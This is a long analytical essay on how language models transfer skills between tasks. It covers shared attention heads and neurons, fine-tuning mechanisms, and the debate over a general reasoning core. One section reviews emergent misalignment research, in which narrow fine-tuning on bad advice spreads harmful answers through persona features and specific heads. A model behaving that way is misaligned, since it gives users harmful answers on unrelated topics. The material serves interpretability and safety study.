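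The models used rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions so that their match depends on the distance between tokens. Without any position encoding, transfer was weaker in most task groups. One possible reason is that related tasks often need the same pattern of movement through the text, such as going from each digit of one number to the matching digit of the other, and rotary encoding makes that pattern easier to reuse.

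Similar transfer occurred in SmolLM-360M, a language model pretrained on ordinary text and code. After fine-tuning on short additions and mazes, later pretraining checkpoints handled longer ones better than earlier checkpoints did. Training on ordinary text might therefore develop components that the new tasks reuse, but more pretraining could also make a model easier to fine-tune for other reasons.

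### Frequency as a common cause

Overlap and accuracy could go together because both depend on how often something appears in the training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues found in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) that models did better on numerical problems whose terms were common in their training data. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common 10% of terms than for the least common 10%.

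The frequency of facts in training data also affects a model's internal representations. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied facts such as the largest city of a country. They measured how reliably they could change a model's answer by treating the relation between country and city as a linear map. This reliability correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names appeared together in training. In OLMo-7B, it was consistently high for relations whose pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times or more on average, however early in training the model reached that number. Recall was also more accurate where the maps were more reliable.

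Most models' training data probably contains many more number words in English than in Spanish or Italian. This could explain why English ranks highest in both overlap and accuracy. Within one language, some number words are also more common than others, which might affect results for individual problems.

The frequency and circuit explanations may be compatible, though, because reading more English number words might improve accuracy by teaching the model to connect them to its numeric circuit. Researchers could separate the two by comparing problems whose number words are equally common and checking whether loading still predicts the answers. The comparison should also hold difficulty constant, because sums of three long numbers are harder in every format and may engage the circuit differently.

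### Competence as a cause of overlap

The causal direction could also be reversed, with success on a format producing the overlap. In the study of number words, this could happen partly through averaging. A neuron's score for a format is its average over all the problems used:

$$\bar a_{\text{format}} = p\,\bar a_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,\bar a_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $p$ is the share of those problems that the model solves. Solved problems rely more on the numeric circuit, so a format with more of them will tend to overlap more with that circuit. The correlations across formats and models may therefore largely repeat the finding about individual problems, instead of adding two independent pieces of evidence.

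De Varda and colleagues partly controlled for differences in difficulty between formats in Llama-3.1-8B by choosing problems so that the model solved 80% in every format. The circuit from any format still predicted which problems the model would solve in any other, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53, so the result for individual problems doesn't depend on some formats being harder than others. Comparing the overlap between formats on these balanced samples would show whether English still ranks first.

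The researchers also built a numeric circuit from problems the model got wrong. Its correlations with correctness in the other formats were −0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.30 to 0.38 for a circuit built from solved problems. This suggests the useful circuit is specific to successful calculation. But the circuit from unsolved problems was built from 400 examples and the other from 1,600, so some of the difference could be noise.

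The ablation measure in the length experiments has a related problem. If a model can't yet add 30-digit numbers, disabling a head can't make it worse at them, while the same ablation may badly damage the longer task. The two tasks will then seem to depend on different heads. Once the model learns the long additions, ablation can harm both tasks, and the measured difference may shrink even if their circuits haven't changed. This matters to the extent that the test included lengths the model couldn't handle. The attention measure doesn't have this problem, so its agreement with transfer in arithmetic is better evidence that the tasks share circuits.

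### Changing the computation directly

An intervention can help settle the causal direction. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested three models that accept both text and images on five tasks, including counting objects and simple arithmetic, and gave each task in both forms. The models usually did better with text. The circuits for the two forms shared only 18% of their components on average, which might seem to explain the gap.

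Low overlap was a poor guide to where the models had trouble. The text and image circuits overlapped by only 12% in the parts that process the question and 38% in the parts that produce the answer, but the researchers could swap either part between the circuits with little loss in performance. Swapping the parts that process the text or image itself reduced performance to the level of random components.

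In later layers, the models' representations of images became more like those of the equivalent text, but apparently too late for the rest of the circuit to make full use of them. Nikankin and colleagues therefore copied the image representations from later layers back into earlier ones. This raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about a third of the gap with text. They chose the layers that worked best for each task, which may have inflated the gain, but the same procedure helped text prompts less in 79% of cases.

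A similar intervention on number words would be more informative than another correlation. Researchers could take problems on which the numeric circuit has a low loading and give the model better representations of the two numbers, but not the answer. If this raised both the circuit's loading and the model's accuracy, but no longer raised accuracy when the circuit was disabled, that would be good evidence that the model had made the mistakes because it failed to engage the circuit.

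## What training on one task does to circuits that other tasks use

The length experiments showed that training on one task can improve performance on another, but this improvement was only correlated with shared attention heads. The experiments didn't show that training had changed what the shared heads do, or that such a change caused the improvement.

In the models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned, the layers with the most important components were mostly not the ones whose attention patterns and activations changed most. A shared circuit may therefore behave much as it did before training, and if so, it can't explain a gain on another task.

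### Freezing or restoring the shared unit

The decisive test is the one proposed at the beginning, which repeats the training on task A with the shared unit U frozen to see whether the gain on task B disappears. Researchers can also train normally and then restore U's old activations, by running the original model on the same text and inserting its value for U into the trained model. These interventions can give different results, because U's activation depends on its input as well as its weights:

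| What training on A improved | U's weights frozen during training | U's old activations restored afterwards | U disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| U itself | Gain on B disappears | Gain on B disappears | Both tasks get worse |
| The input that U receives | Gain on B remains | Gain on B disappears | Both tasks get worse |
| Something unrelated to U, such as the form of the answer | Gain on B remains | Gain on B remains | Both tasks get worse |

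Disabling U can't separate these explanations, because both tasks need U whatever the training improved.

The intervention should leave performance on A largely intact. Otherwise, it may just have prevented the model from learning A or undone what it learned. Researchers should also freeze or restore a matched set of other units to check that the effect is specific to U. Freezing can still understate U's role, since a model with redundant routes may reach the same gain by changing other parts. Restoring old activations can overstate it, because the rest of the model may have adapted to the new ones.

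Weights from an earlier task can also speed up learning on a new one simply because they are larger. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) studies convolutional networks that memorize one set of random labels and then another. Keeping only the fully connected weights from the first task and resetting the rest preserved much of the transfer. The growth of these weights during training fully explained this effect, since larger weights produce larger updates and so faster learning. The convolutional weights also carried transfer, but their size didn't explain it.

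### Entity tracking after training on arithmetic

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to trace a gain to an existing circuit. They told models which object was in each of seven boxes, then asked what was in one of them. Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, did so 82% of the time. The question was whether the fine-tuned models had a new circuit for this task or a better version of the old one.

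In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that act in four steps:

1. Structure-reader heads seem to collect information about each statement.
2. Position-detector heads use it to find where the right object is in the text.
3. Position-transmitter heads carry that position to the end of the prompt.
4. Value-fetcher heads attend to the object at that position and copy it.

With all other heads disabled, the same 72 heads were 73% accurate in Goat and 72% in FLoat, which Prakash and colleagues report as 88% to 89% of the full models' accuracy. But the full models gained 16 points over the original model, and the circuit alone is only 6 or 7 points better than it. Some of those points could come from changes in the MLPs, all of which the researchers left intact. When they searched the arithmetic models directly, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained almost all of the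 original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

The researchers introduced cross-model activation patching to find which step had improved. This method copies an activation from one model to another on the same prompt, whereas ordinary patching copies it between two prompts in one model. The researchers ran Goat on a question about boxes, stored the output of a group of heads, and inserted it at the same place in Llama-7B, whose later layers then completed the answer. This works only if both models encode the information in compatible ways, which is plausible because Goat began with Llama's weights.

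Inserting the arithmetic models' value fetcher outputs into Llama-7B made it as accurate as those models. Inserting their position transmitter outputs produced a substantial part of the gain. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism instead of creating a new one.

There is good evidence that the old mechanism survived, but weaker evidence about which step improved. Value fetchers write the answer, so their outputs reflect improvements anywhere earlier in the model. The position transmitters are more informative because they mostly carry a position rather than the object itself, but they too depend on earlier layers. A direct test would be to fine-tune Llama-7B on arithmetic with the weights of the 72 heads frozen and see whether it still improved at tracking objects.

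### Learning when to use existing mechanisms

Training can also improve a skill by changing when a model uses a mechanism, without improving the mechanism. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this explanation for models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They compared nine such models with the base models they were trained from. Four were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, and four with distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. The ninth was trained with both.

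They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in each model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that makes the base model take that step when added to its activations. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Whenever the reasoning model would choose a different token, its activations determine which vector to add. The measure of success is the share of the gap in accuracy that the hybrid closes:

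$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{hybrid}} - \text{acc}_{\text{base}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{reasoning}} - \text{acc}_{\text{base}}}$$

On grade-school math, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the model trained by reinforcement learning 97.2%, so the hybrid closed about 94% of the gap. Over three math tests, recovery averaged 76% for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. For the four distilled models, it averaged only about 8%. (Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, which matches their results if the average includes the model with both kinds of training.)

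They infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation also changes the steps. Their controls support the first half of this claim. In tests on two of the reinforcement-learning models, choosing the kind of step at random lowered recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. The hybrid also received a vector on only 5% to 12% of tokens, which left little opportunity for the vectors to determine the answer.

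Although the average was high, the hybrids closed only about half of the gap on the two harder tests in the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning. The rest of the gap could come from new or improved mechanisms, or from timing too complex for a few vectors to reproduce. The low recovery for distilled models is also ambiguous, since Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that a better method of finding vectors might raise it.

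Other results have more than one possible explanation. Venhoff and colleagues cite research in which very small additions to a model's weights recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. This suggests that the model already had most of the mechanisms it needed, though a small change could also connect existing components into a new circuit. Li and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on mathematics mainly changed the connections between components and added or removed few components from the circuits.

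If reinforcement learning teaches a model when to check its results, freezing the components that do the checking wouldn't stop it from learning this. Whether the improvement carried over to law or biology would depend on whether the model applied the new timing there too. These experiments can't show whether it would, since all three tests were mathematical.

### Converting a model to masked diffusion

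More drastic training can replace much of a circuit while the model gets better at the circuit's task. Developers can continue training an ordinary model, which predicts text from left to right, to turn it into a masked diffusion model. A masked diffusion model fills in hidden tokens over several rounds and can use the text on both sides of a gap.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two models before and after this conversion. For each task, they took the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores, using only examples that both versions solved. They also calculated the average layer of each circuit, weighted by the importance of its components:

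| Task | Overlap, Qwen2.5-7B and Dream | Average layer before and after | Overlap, LLaMA-2-7B and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew-and-Robert task | 0.193 | 17.5, 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2, 19.8 |
| Naming a later year | 0.290 | 18.7, 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3, 11.7 |
| Filling a gap in a passage | 0.225 | 13.7, 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1, 3.9 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5, 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1, 5.3 |

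In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, so each choice depends on the rest of the expression. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves more of a circuit when the earlier text alone determines the answer, and reorganizes it when the answer depends on the whole sequence. The change in layers supports this conclusion better than the overlap does. In the Qwen pair, the gap-filling circuits overlap more than the Matthew-and-Robert circuits, even though the gap-filling circuits move about ten layers earlier.

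Ablating the shared edges, which had survived in the Matthew-and-Robert circuit, lowered accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of edges outside the shared set left it at 92.4%. The model therefore still used some of the old circuit.

Accuracy on Countdown rose from 23.6% in Qwen to 47.7% in Dream, although the two models' circuits shared almost no edges. This improvement is hard to explain as the strengthening of an old circuit. However, converting Qwen to Dream changed the training data, the objective and the way the model generates text together, so it isn't clear which change caused the improvement or the new circuit.

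### From formal languages to English

Training on artificial data before ordinary text makes it easier to isolate transfer, because the model starts with no language skills. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, first trained models on formal languages, sets of strings that follow exact rules. The most useful was Shuffle Dyck, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket but pairs may cross, as in "([)]". Its crossing pairs resemble some long-distance dependencies between words.

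Models with 160 million parameters that trained on such strings of brackets for 500 steps, then on English for 10,000, were better at predicting English and at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones than models that trained on English alone. A billion-parameter model that started with brackets needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss as one trained only on English. Starting with random strings made the models worse at predicting English, and starting with strings that repeat themselves didn't help, which agrees with the disappointing results of copying practice described earlier.

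To test for reuse, Hu and colleagues identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for a model's performance on a bracket task. They then trained the model on English and disabled the other half. With only the bracket heads active, the model predicted English and judged grammar better than it did with a random half active or with only the other half active.

This is good evidence that the model kept using these heads, but there is some evidence that they didn't account for the whole gain. Disabling the other heads particularly damaged judgments about the forms of words, yet earlier training on brackets had improved those judgments too.

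Resetting weights between the two training stages comes closer to a decisive test. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes models that first learned to predict grids of cells that update according to their neighbors. Resetting the attention weights before language training reduced the benefit of the first stage the most. Keeping the MLP weights was harmful when the language training used web text.

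*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports similar results for simple algorithms. When a model learned to copy before learning to find an item in a long sequence, transferring only the attention weights gave 80 points higher accuracy than transferring the whole model. Reversed addition was an exception, where transferring only the MLPs worked better. In an earlier study, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), attention weights also carried transfer most consistently. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), models that had first learned synthetic grammars or music needed smaller changes to their attention weights to learn language.

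These results suggest that ways of moving information between positions carry over more easily than what MLPs compute at each position. But the researchers reset all the weights of one type at once. To connect the gain to a particular circuit, they would need to reset only a few heads and compare the effect with that of resetting other heads.

Training on one task can slow the learning of a closely related task if the second needs different representations. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) studies small networks that do modular arithmetic. Networks that had learned addition needed 1,800 to 2,020 passes through the data to learn multiplication, while a new network needed 1,200. Multiplication and addition use different frequencies to represent their inputs. Subtraction uses the same frequencies as addition, and networks that concentrated the addition circuit in fewer neurons always learned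 subtraction faster.

### From bad advice to broad misalignment

Transfer can also spread unwanted behavior. A model fine-tuned on insecure code or bad medical advice may begin to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes this to training that activates features for "misaligned personas". If the model uses the same persona features across topics, changing them through training on one topic will affect its answers on the others.

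The OpenAI researchers found one "toxic persona" feature that had an especially strong effect on misalignment. Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less misaligned. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, could also reverse the misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this account to four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, while adjusting single features in misaligned models brought the rate nearly back to normal. The web pages most closely associated with these features often described villains and domination.

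Such interventions show that persona features can cause broad misalignment, but not that fine-tuning depends on them to produce it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether it does, using a model with 14 billion parameters. The model read identical answers after descriptions of the writer as either reckless or careful, and Nadaf used the differences in its activations to find a few persona directions. These directions were similar across four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code, before any harmful training.

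When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions instead left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the experiment can't separate an effect on transfer from an effect on learning the original task. The result also follows partly from how it was measured, since Nadaf used the same alignment scores to judge both behaviors.

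An intervention on the weights gave the opposite result. Nadaf prevented the matrices that write to the residual stream from changing along the persona directions. The model still learned most of the narrow behavior, and broad misalignment was almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Training may instead have made the persona more active by changing earlier computations that influence it, in which case the persona representation could still mediate the transfer.

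In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) restored individual attention heads in three fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous extreme-sports advice. In each copy, they chose the five heads whose outputs most moved the original model's activations toward those typical of misaligned answers. Three of the five were the same in every copy.

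They then replaced the five heads' outputs with the original model's outputs on the same text. As a control, they did this with ten random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no heads restored | Five chosen heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
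| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained at least as coherent as before. The three common heads also had similar effects in each copy. When Haseeb and Tahir moved these heads' outputs from one fine-tuned copy to another, the outputs reproduced 59% to 119% of the heads' usual effect on the preference for misaligned answers. This is fairly strong evidence that much of the unwanted transfer passes through these heads, although the test used only nine prompts.

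The restoration isolates transfer only if the model still gives bad advice on the subject it trained on. Because Haseeb and Tahir restored activations, the heads may only be passing on changes from earlier layers. Fine-tuning the model again with these heads' weights frozen would show whether those weights have to change.

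## Whether the evidence points to a general reasoning core

Freezing or restoring a few attention heads can show whether one skill depends on them. The idea of a general reasoning core is broader because it concerns how a model organizes reasoning in every domain. An experiment can be strong evidence against one version of this idea without affecting the others.

### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that a model has a single reasoning procedure, carried out by the same attention heads and neurons whether the question is about algebra, contracts or cells. Other parts of the model would supply the facts and the wording. Disabling the procedure should then impair reasoning in every domain but leave grammar and simple recall mostly intact.

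In a more modest version, models would have common parts for jobs such as copying, finding relevant information and keeping track of variables, plus a common format for passing results along. They would combine these shared parts with domain-specific ones. Disabling a shared part should damage the tasks that need it, in any domain, but no single part would be necessary for all reasoning.

The weakest version of the claim that models have a general reasoning core concerns only test scores. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, a single number, called a general factor, accounts for much of the difference in their scores. This version implies nothing about what researchers should find inside the models.

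### Yudkowsky's compact core

The argument over a single procedure predates today's language models. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects exchanges, mostly from late 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Part of their disagreement was about what intelligence consists of.

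Yudkowsky later described the core in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. The list is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. He argues that there is roughly one set of right answers to questions such as what the world is like, how to find out, and which actions would change it. Wrong beliefs lead to wrong predictions, and training corrects both the beliefs and the faulty way they were formed. Even a simple training process should therefore push very different systems toward the same answers. He concludes that intelligence has a "relatively simple core structure", and that this is why general intelligence exists at all, instead of many unrelated special-purpose solutions.

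Yudkowsky's main evidence is the human brain. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* describes general intelligence as whatever lets people do astrophysics, although evolution never selected for that skill. In the debate, Yudkowsky also compared humans with chimpanzees. Their brains have similar architectures, so a fairly small change seems to have produced a very large gain in ability. He admitted that this was only suggestive.

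Humans can do astrophysics, which shows that abilities can extend far beyond the tasks that shaped them. A general reasoning core might explain this, but so might a set of tools that people can combine in new ways, with language and culture to pass on the results.

In Yudkowsky's arithmetic analogy, a system trained on enough problems would come to reflect the common core of arithmetic, so teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555 probably wouldn't carry over to new problems. Current models fit this analogy only partly. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, reuses its addition neurons for months and hours but can't do explicit modular arithmetic. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because his claim is about systems that training has made much more powerful.

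*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, whose author doesn't claim to speak for Yudkowsky, goes further and treats general intelligence as all or nothing. Systems that have it would work in a qualitatively different way from those that lack it. If that is right, gradual improvement in the circuits of weaker models is weak evidence about what happens at the threshold.

### Hanson's many tools

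In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 AI Impacts interview, Hanson argues that intelligence comes from having many tools, none of them fully general. He sees no reason for mental tools to differ from tools in the wider economy, where most of the value lies in the more specific ones. For example, he thinks insects' intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings, which AI researchers still couldn't reproduce. He also recalls that researchers in the 1960s expected a program that mastered chess to be able to do anything, because they underestimated the range of other problems.

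Hanson's example in the debate was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He understood the key ideas long before others did, yet his team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson explains this by arguing that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that such insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

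He also disagrees with Yudkowsky about the research on human origins, which he thinks suggests that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain. Evidence of an important architectural difference between human and other primate brains would influence him, as would examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

Hanson's evidence is mostly about how people invent things, but a single training run can teach a language model thousands of small tools at once. A model could therefore be a collection of tools internally and still arrive as a single large advance. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* illustrates this with invented costs, in response to Eric Drexler's picture of AI as many specialized services. If a general system costs \$999 billion to create and \$1 billion to adapt to each task, automating the first task costs \$1 trillion, but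 the next hundred cost only \$100 billion together. Progress would look sudden regardless of which circuits made the system cheap to adapt.

Hanson's view is closer to a single toolkit shared across subjects than to a separate set of tools for each one. A tool for comparing two quantities is narrow, but physics and accounting could both use it.

### A general factor without a general mechanism

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why test scores rise and fall together. If every pair of $k$ tests has the same correlation $r$, the largest factor accounts for this share of the variation in scores:

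$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

With ten tests and correlations of 0.5, the share is 55%, which could easily look like evidence of a single ability.

The same result can arise without a general reasoning core. In an invented example, a model has 1,000 tools whose quality varies independently from model to model. Each test draws on a random half of the tools, and the score is the sum of their quality. Any two tests share about 250 of their 500 tools, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, and the largest factor again accounts for about 55% of the variance. Yet only about one of the 1,000 tools contributes to all ten tests. Critics of a general factor in human intelligence have made this argument since the early twentieth century.

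Language models' scores can also rise together simply because developers usually improve models by making them larger and training them on more, and more varied, data, which helps in most subjects at once. Comparing small and large models would therefore produce a strong general factor even if every subject had its own neurons. Comparing models of similar size and training would remove much of this effect, but the remaining correlations could still come from overlapping sets of tools.

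A general factor is also weak evidence about transfer, because it describes differences between models trained on broadly similar mixtures of text, not the effect of training one model on a single subject.

### Running the same layers twice

In *CircuitProbe*, Panuganti (2026) claims to locate reasoning in particular layers. The method repeats a block of consecutive layers, usually three to five, as the model runs and needs no further training. If repeating the block improves reasoning, Panuganti calls the block a reasoning circuit. This use of "circuit" is much coarser than in most research on shared heads, since the block includes everything in its layers.

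Testing every possible block takes many hours on a graphics processor, so CircuitProbe predicts which blocks will work from how much each layer changes the residual stream:

$$\Delta_i = \lVert h_i - h_{i-1} \rVert_2$$

In the earliest layers, $\Delta_i$ varies greatly from one layer to the next. The method looks for the point where $\Delta_i$ stabilizes, usually 10% to 25% of the way through the model, and for late layers that make unusually large changes.

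Panuganti tested repeated blocks on 100 grade-school math problems and 150 questions about causes, logical order and dates:

| Model | Parameters | Original accuracy | Accuracy with repeated layers | Change in right answers, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
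| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7.2 billion | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

Scores on two independent tests of this length would often differ by about 11 right answers through chance alone. Reusing the same questions should reduce that noise, but only TinyLlama's gain is clearly large.

On a separate reasoning test, repeating layers 2 to 5 raised Mistral's score from 29.4% to 70.6%. These percentages match 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17, so the test was probably very short. The block was also the best of 12 that Panuganti tried, and the same model got worse on the longer test.

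Even a reliable gain wouldn't establish that these layers specialize in reasoning. CircuitProbe predicted the same starting layer whether or not its sample text involved reasoning, and whether the text was in English, Hindi, Chinese or French. Panuganti concludes that reasoning circuits are a fixed property of the model, but the signal might just mark where the model finishes its early processing of any text.

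In Qwen2.5-7B, repeating layers 23 to 26 lowered the math score by 33.1% but left the score on the short reasoning test at 100%. Repeating a block can therefore disrupt calculation without disrupting other reasoning, which is hard to explain if both rely on a single procedure. To support a general reasoning core, researchers would need to show that repeating one block improves reasoning in several domains more than it improves grammar or recall.

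### Weights that many inputs use

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) separated a model's weights by how widely the model uses them. It measured this by loss curvature, which is how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights move in a certain direction.

Earlier research found high curvature around individual memorized examples, because a small change to the weights can stop the model from reproducing the exact text. Averaging the curvature over many examples reverses this pattern. Suppose one direction in weight space has a curvature of 100 for one example in 1,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 2 for all of them. Their averages are 0.1 and 2. High average curvature therefore tends to indicate weights that the model uses for many inputs.

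Calculating every curvature in a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation. For a weight matrix $W$, let $a$ be the activations that enter it and $g$ the slopes of the loss with respect to its output. The approximate curvature is

$$F_W \approx \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}] \otimes \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}]$$

The two averages have main directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, with strengths $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$. These directions split the matrix into pieces:

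$$W = \sum_{i,j} \big(u_i^{\top} W v_j\big)\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

The curvature of each piece is $\lambda_i \mu_j$. It is high when inputs often activate the piece and the loss is sensitive to its output.

The researchers edited OLMo-2 7B by keeping the pieces with the highest curvature until they accounted for 60% of the total, and deleting the others. They did this to two of the MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. The effect depended strongly on the task:

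| Kind of task | Share of original performance remaining |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote exactly the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on difficult mathematics exam questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on computer science questions stayed at about 26%. The edited model mostly kept its accuracy on common facts, but accuracy on the rarest kind, such as who runs a company, fell by 78%.

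This is good evidence that calculation and non-numerical logic depend on partly different weights. A factor analysis could miss the difference because stronger models are usually better at both.

The experiment doesn't show that the surviving weights are a reasoning core. The researchers edited MLPs in only three layers, which they chose because editing them removed memorized text effectively. Logic may have survived because it depends on attention heads or other layers. The percentages can also overstate how well logic survived, since a model that guesses between "true" and "false" will be right half the time, while one that guesses at a sum will almost always be wrong. And the weights that many inputs use must include those for grammar and common words.

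"Narrowly used" also needs qualifying, because Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on a sample of ordinary training text, where most tokens don't require addition. Neurons that add numbers in equations, dates and recipes could be general within arithmetic and still have low average curvature. They acknowledge that rarely used directions might contain precise and sophisticated structure rather than memorized answers. They also suggest that smaller models might be able to specialize in reasoning. A small model that reasoned well in several domains while looking up its facts would be stronger evidence of a separable reasoning core than a model that can still do logic after an edit.

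### Whether different models reason alike

If training pushes every capable system toward the same core, as Yudkowsky argues, separately trained models should reason in similar ways. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that they don't. They compared 14 models on 800 problems testing mathematics, science, common sense and the ability to avoid popular misconceptions, and added two larger models in some tests.

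Their main measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ contain two models' activations, with one row per problem and the average activation subtracted:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

The value, which can't exceed 1, is high when the two models represent the same problems as similar or different, even if they use different directions to do so.

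Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be right. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models represent problems similarly but reason about them differently.

This large drop is hard to interpret. Late layers prepare the output, and these models have different vocabularies, so their late layers would differ somewhat even if the models had reached the answer in the same way. The same work also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers and doesn't explain how this fits with 0.274. Models with random, untrained weights were also more alike (0.864) than trained models (0.612). High CKA can therefore come from the transformer design alone, and two models could perform the same steps without having a high CKA.

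Mathematics differed from the other subjects. Models were more alike on math problems that most of them solved (0.89) than on those that most got wrong (0.76), while in science and misconceptions they were more alike on the problems they got wrong. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models have to resemble one another. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, but it fits the circular number representations that other researchers found in three separate models.

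In OLMo-2, however, arithmetic depended heavily on weights that few other tasks used. Different models can therefore develop similar mechanisms because a task requires them, even if those mechanisms are of little use for anything else. Similarity between models is weak evidence of a general reasoning core unless the same mechanisms also serve several domains within each model.

### Shared blocks and separate neurons

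The evidence on sharing within a single model seems to conflict. Unrelated tasks share most of their components, and every circuit that Hanna and colleagues extracted contained every MLP block. But Han and colleagues found that the top neurons for tasks in different domains overlapped by only 3.0% on average.

The number of neurons in a block explains much of the conflict. Suppose a block has 10,000 neurons and each task relies on one neuron in 1,000, scattered at random through the model. An average block would hold ten of a task's neurons, and the chance of a block holding none would be about 1 in 22,000. Nearly every task would then use every block, even if no two tasks had a neuron in common. A task's neurons aren't really scattered at random, but sharing whole MLP blocks is still close to what you would expect without any shared mechanism. The same reasoning applies to the "standing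 committee" of experts, since each expert contains many neurons.

For attention heads, however, the evidence of reuse includes what the heads do, such as copying both names and colors. The best evidence that tasks use separate components concerns MLP neurons, so tasks may well share the heads that move information but not the neurons that compute what follows from it. The experiments that reset weights between two stages of training also support this, since attention weights usually accounted for more of the benefit than MLP weights.

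Together, the findings suggest that tasks draw on a shared set of circuits, rather than all using a single procedure or each using entirely separate circuits. A common format such as the J-space is also consistent with this.

However, the case against a single procedure is incomplete. Han and colleagues' method would miss neurons that were equally active on both prompts of a pair, and nobody knows what most of the shared MLP blocks contribute.

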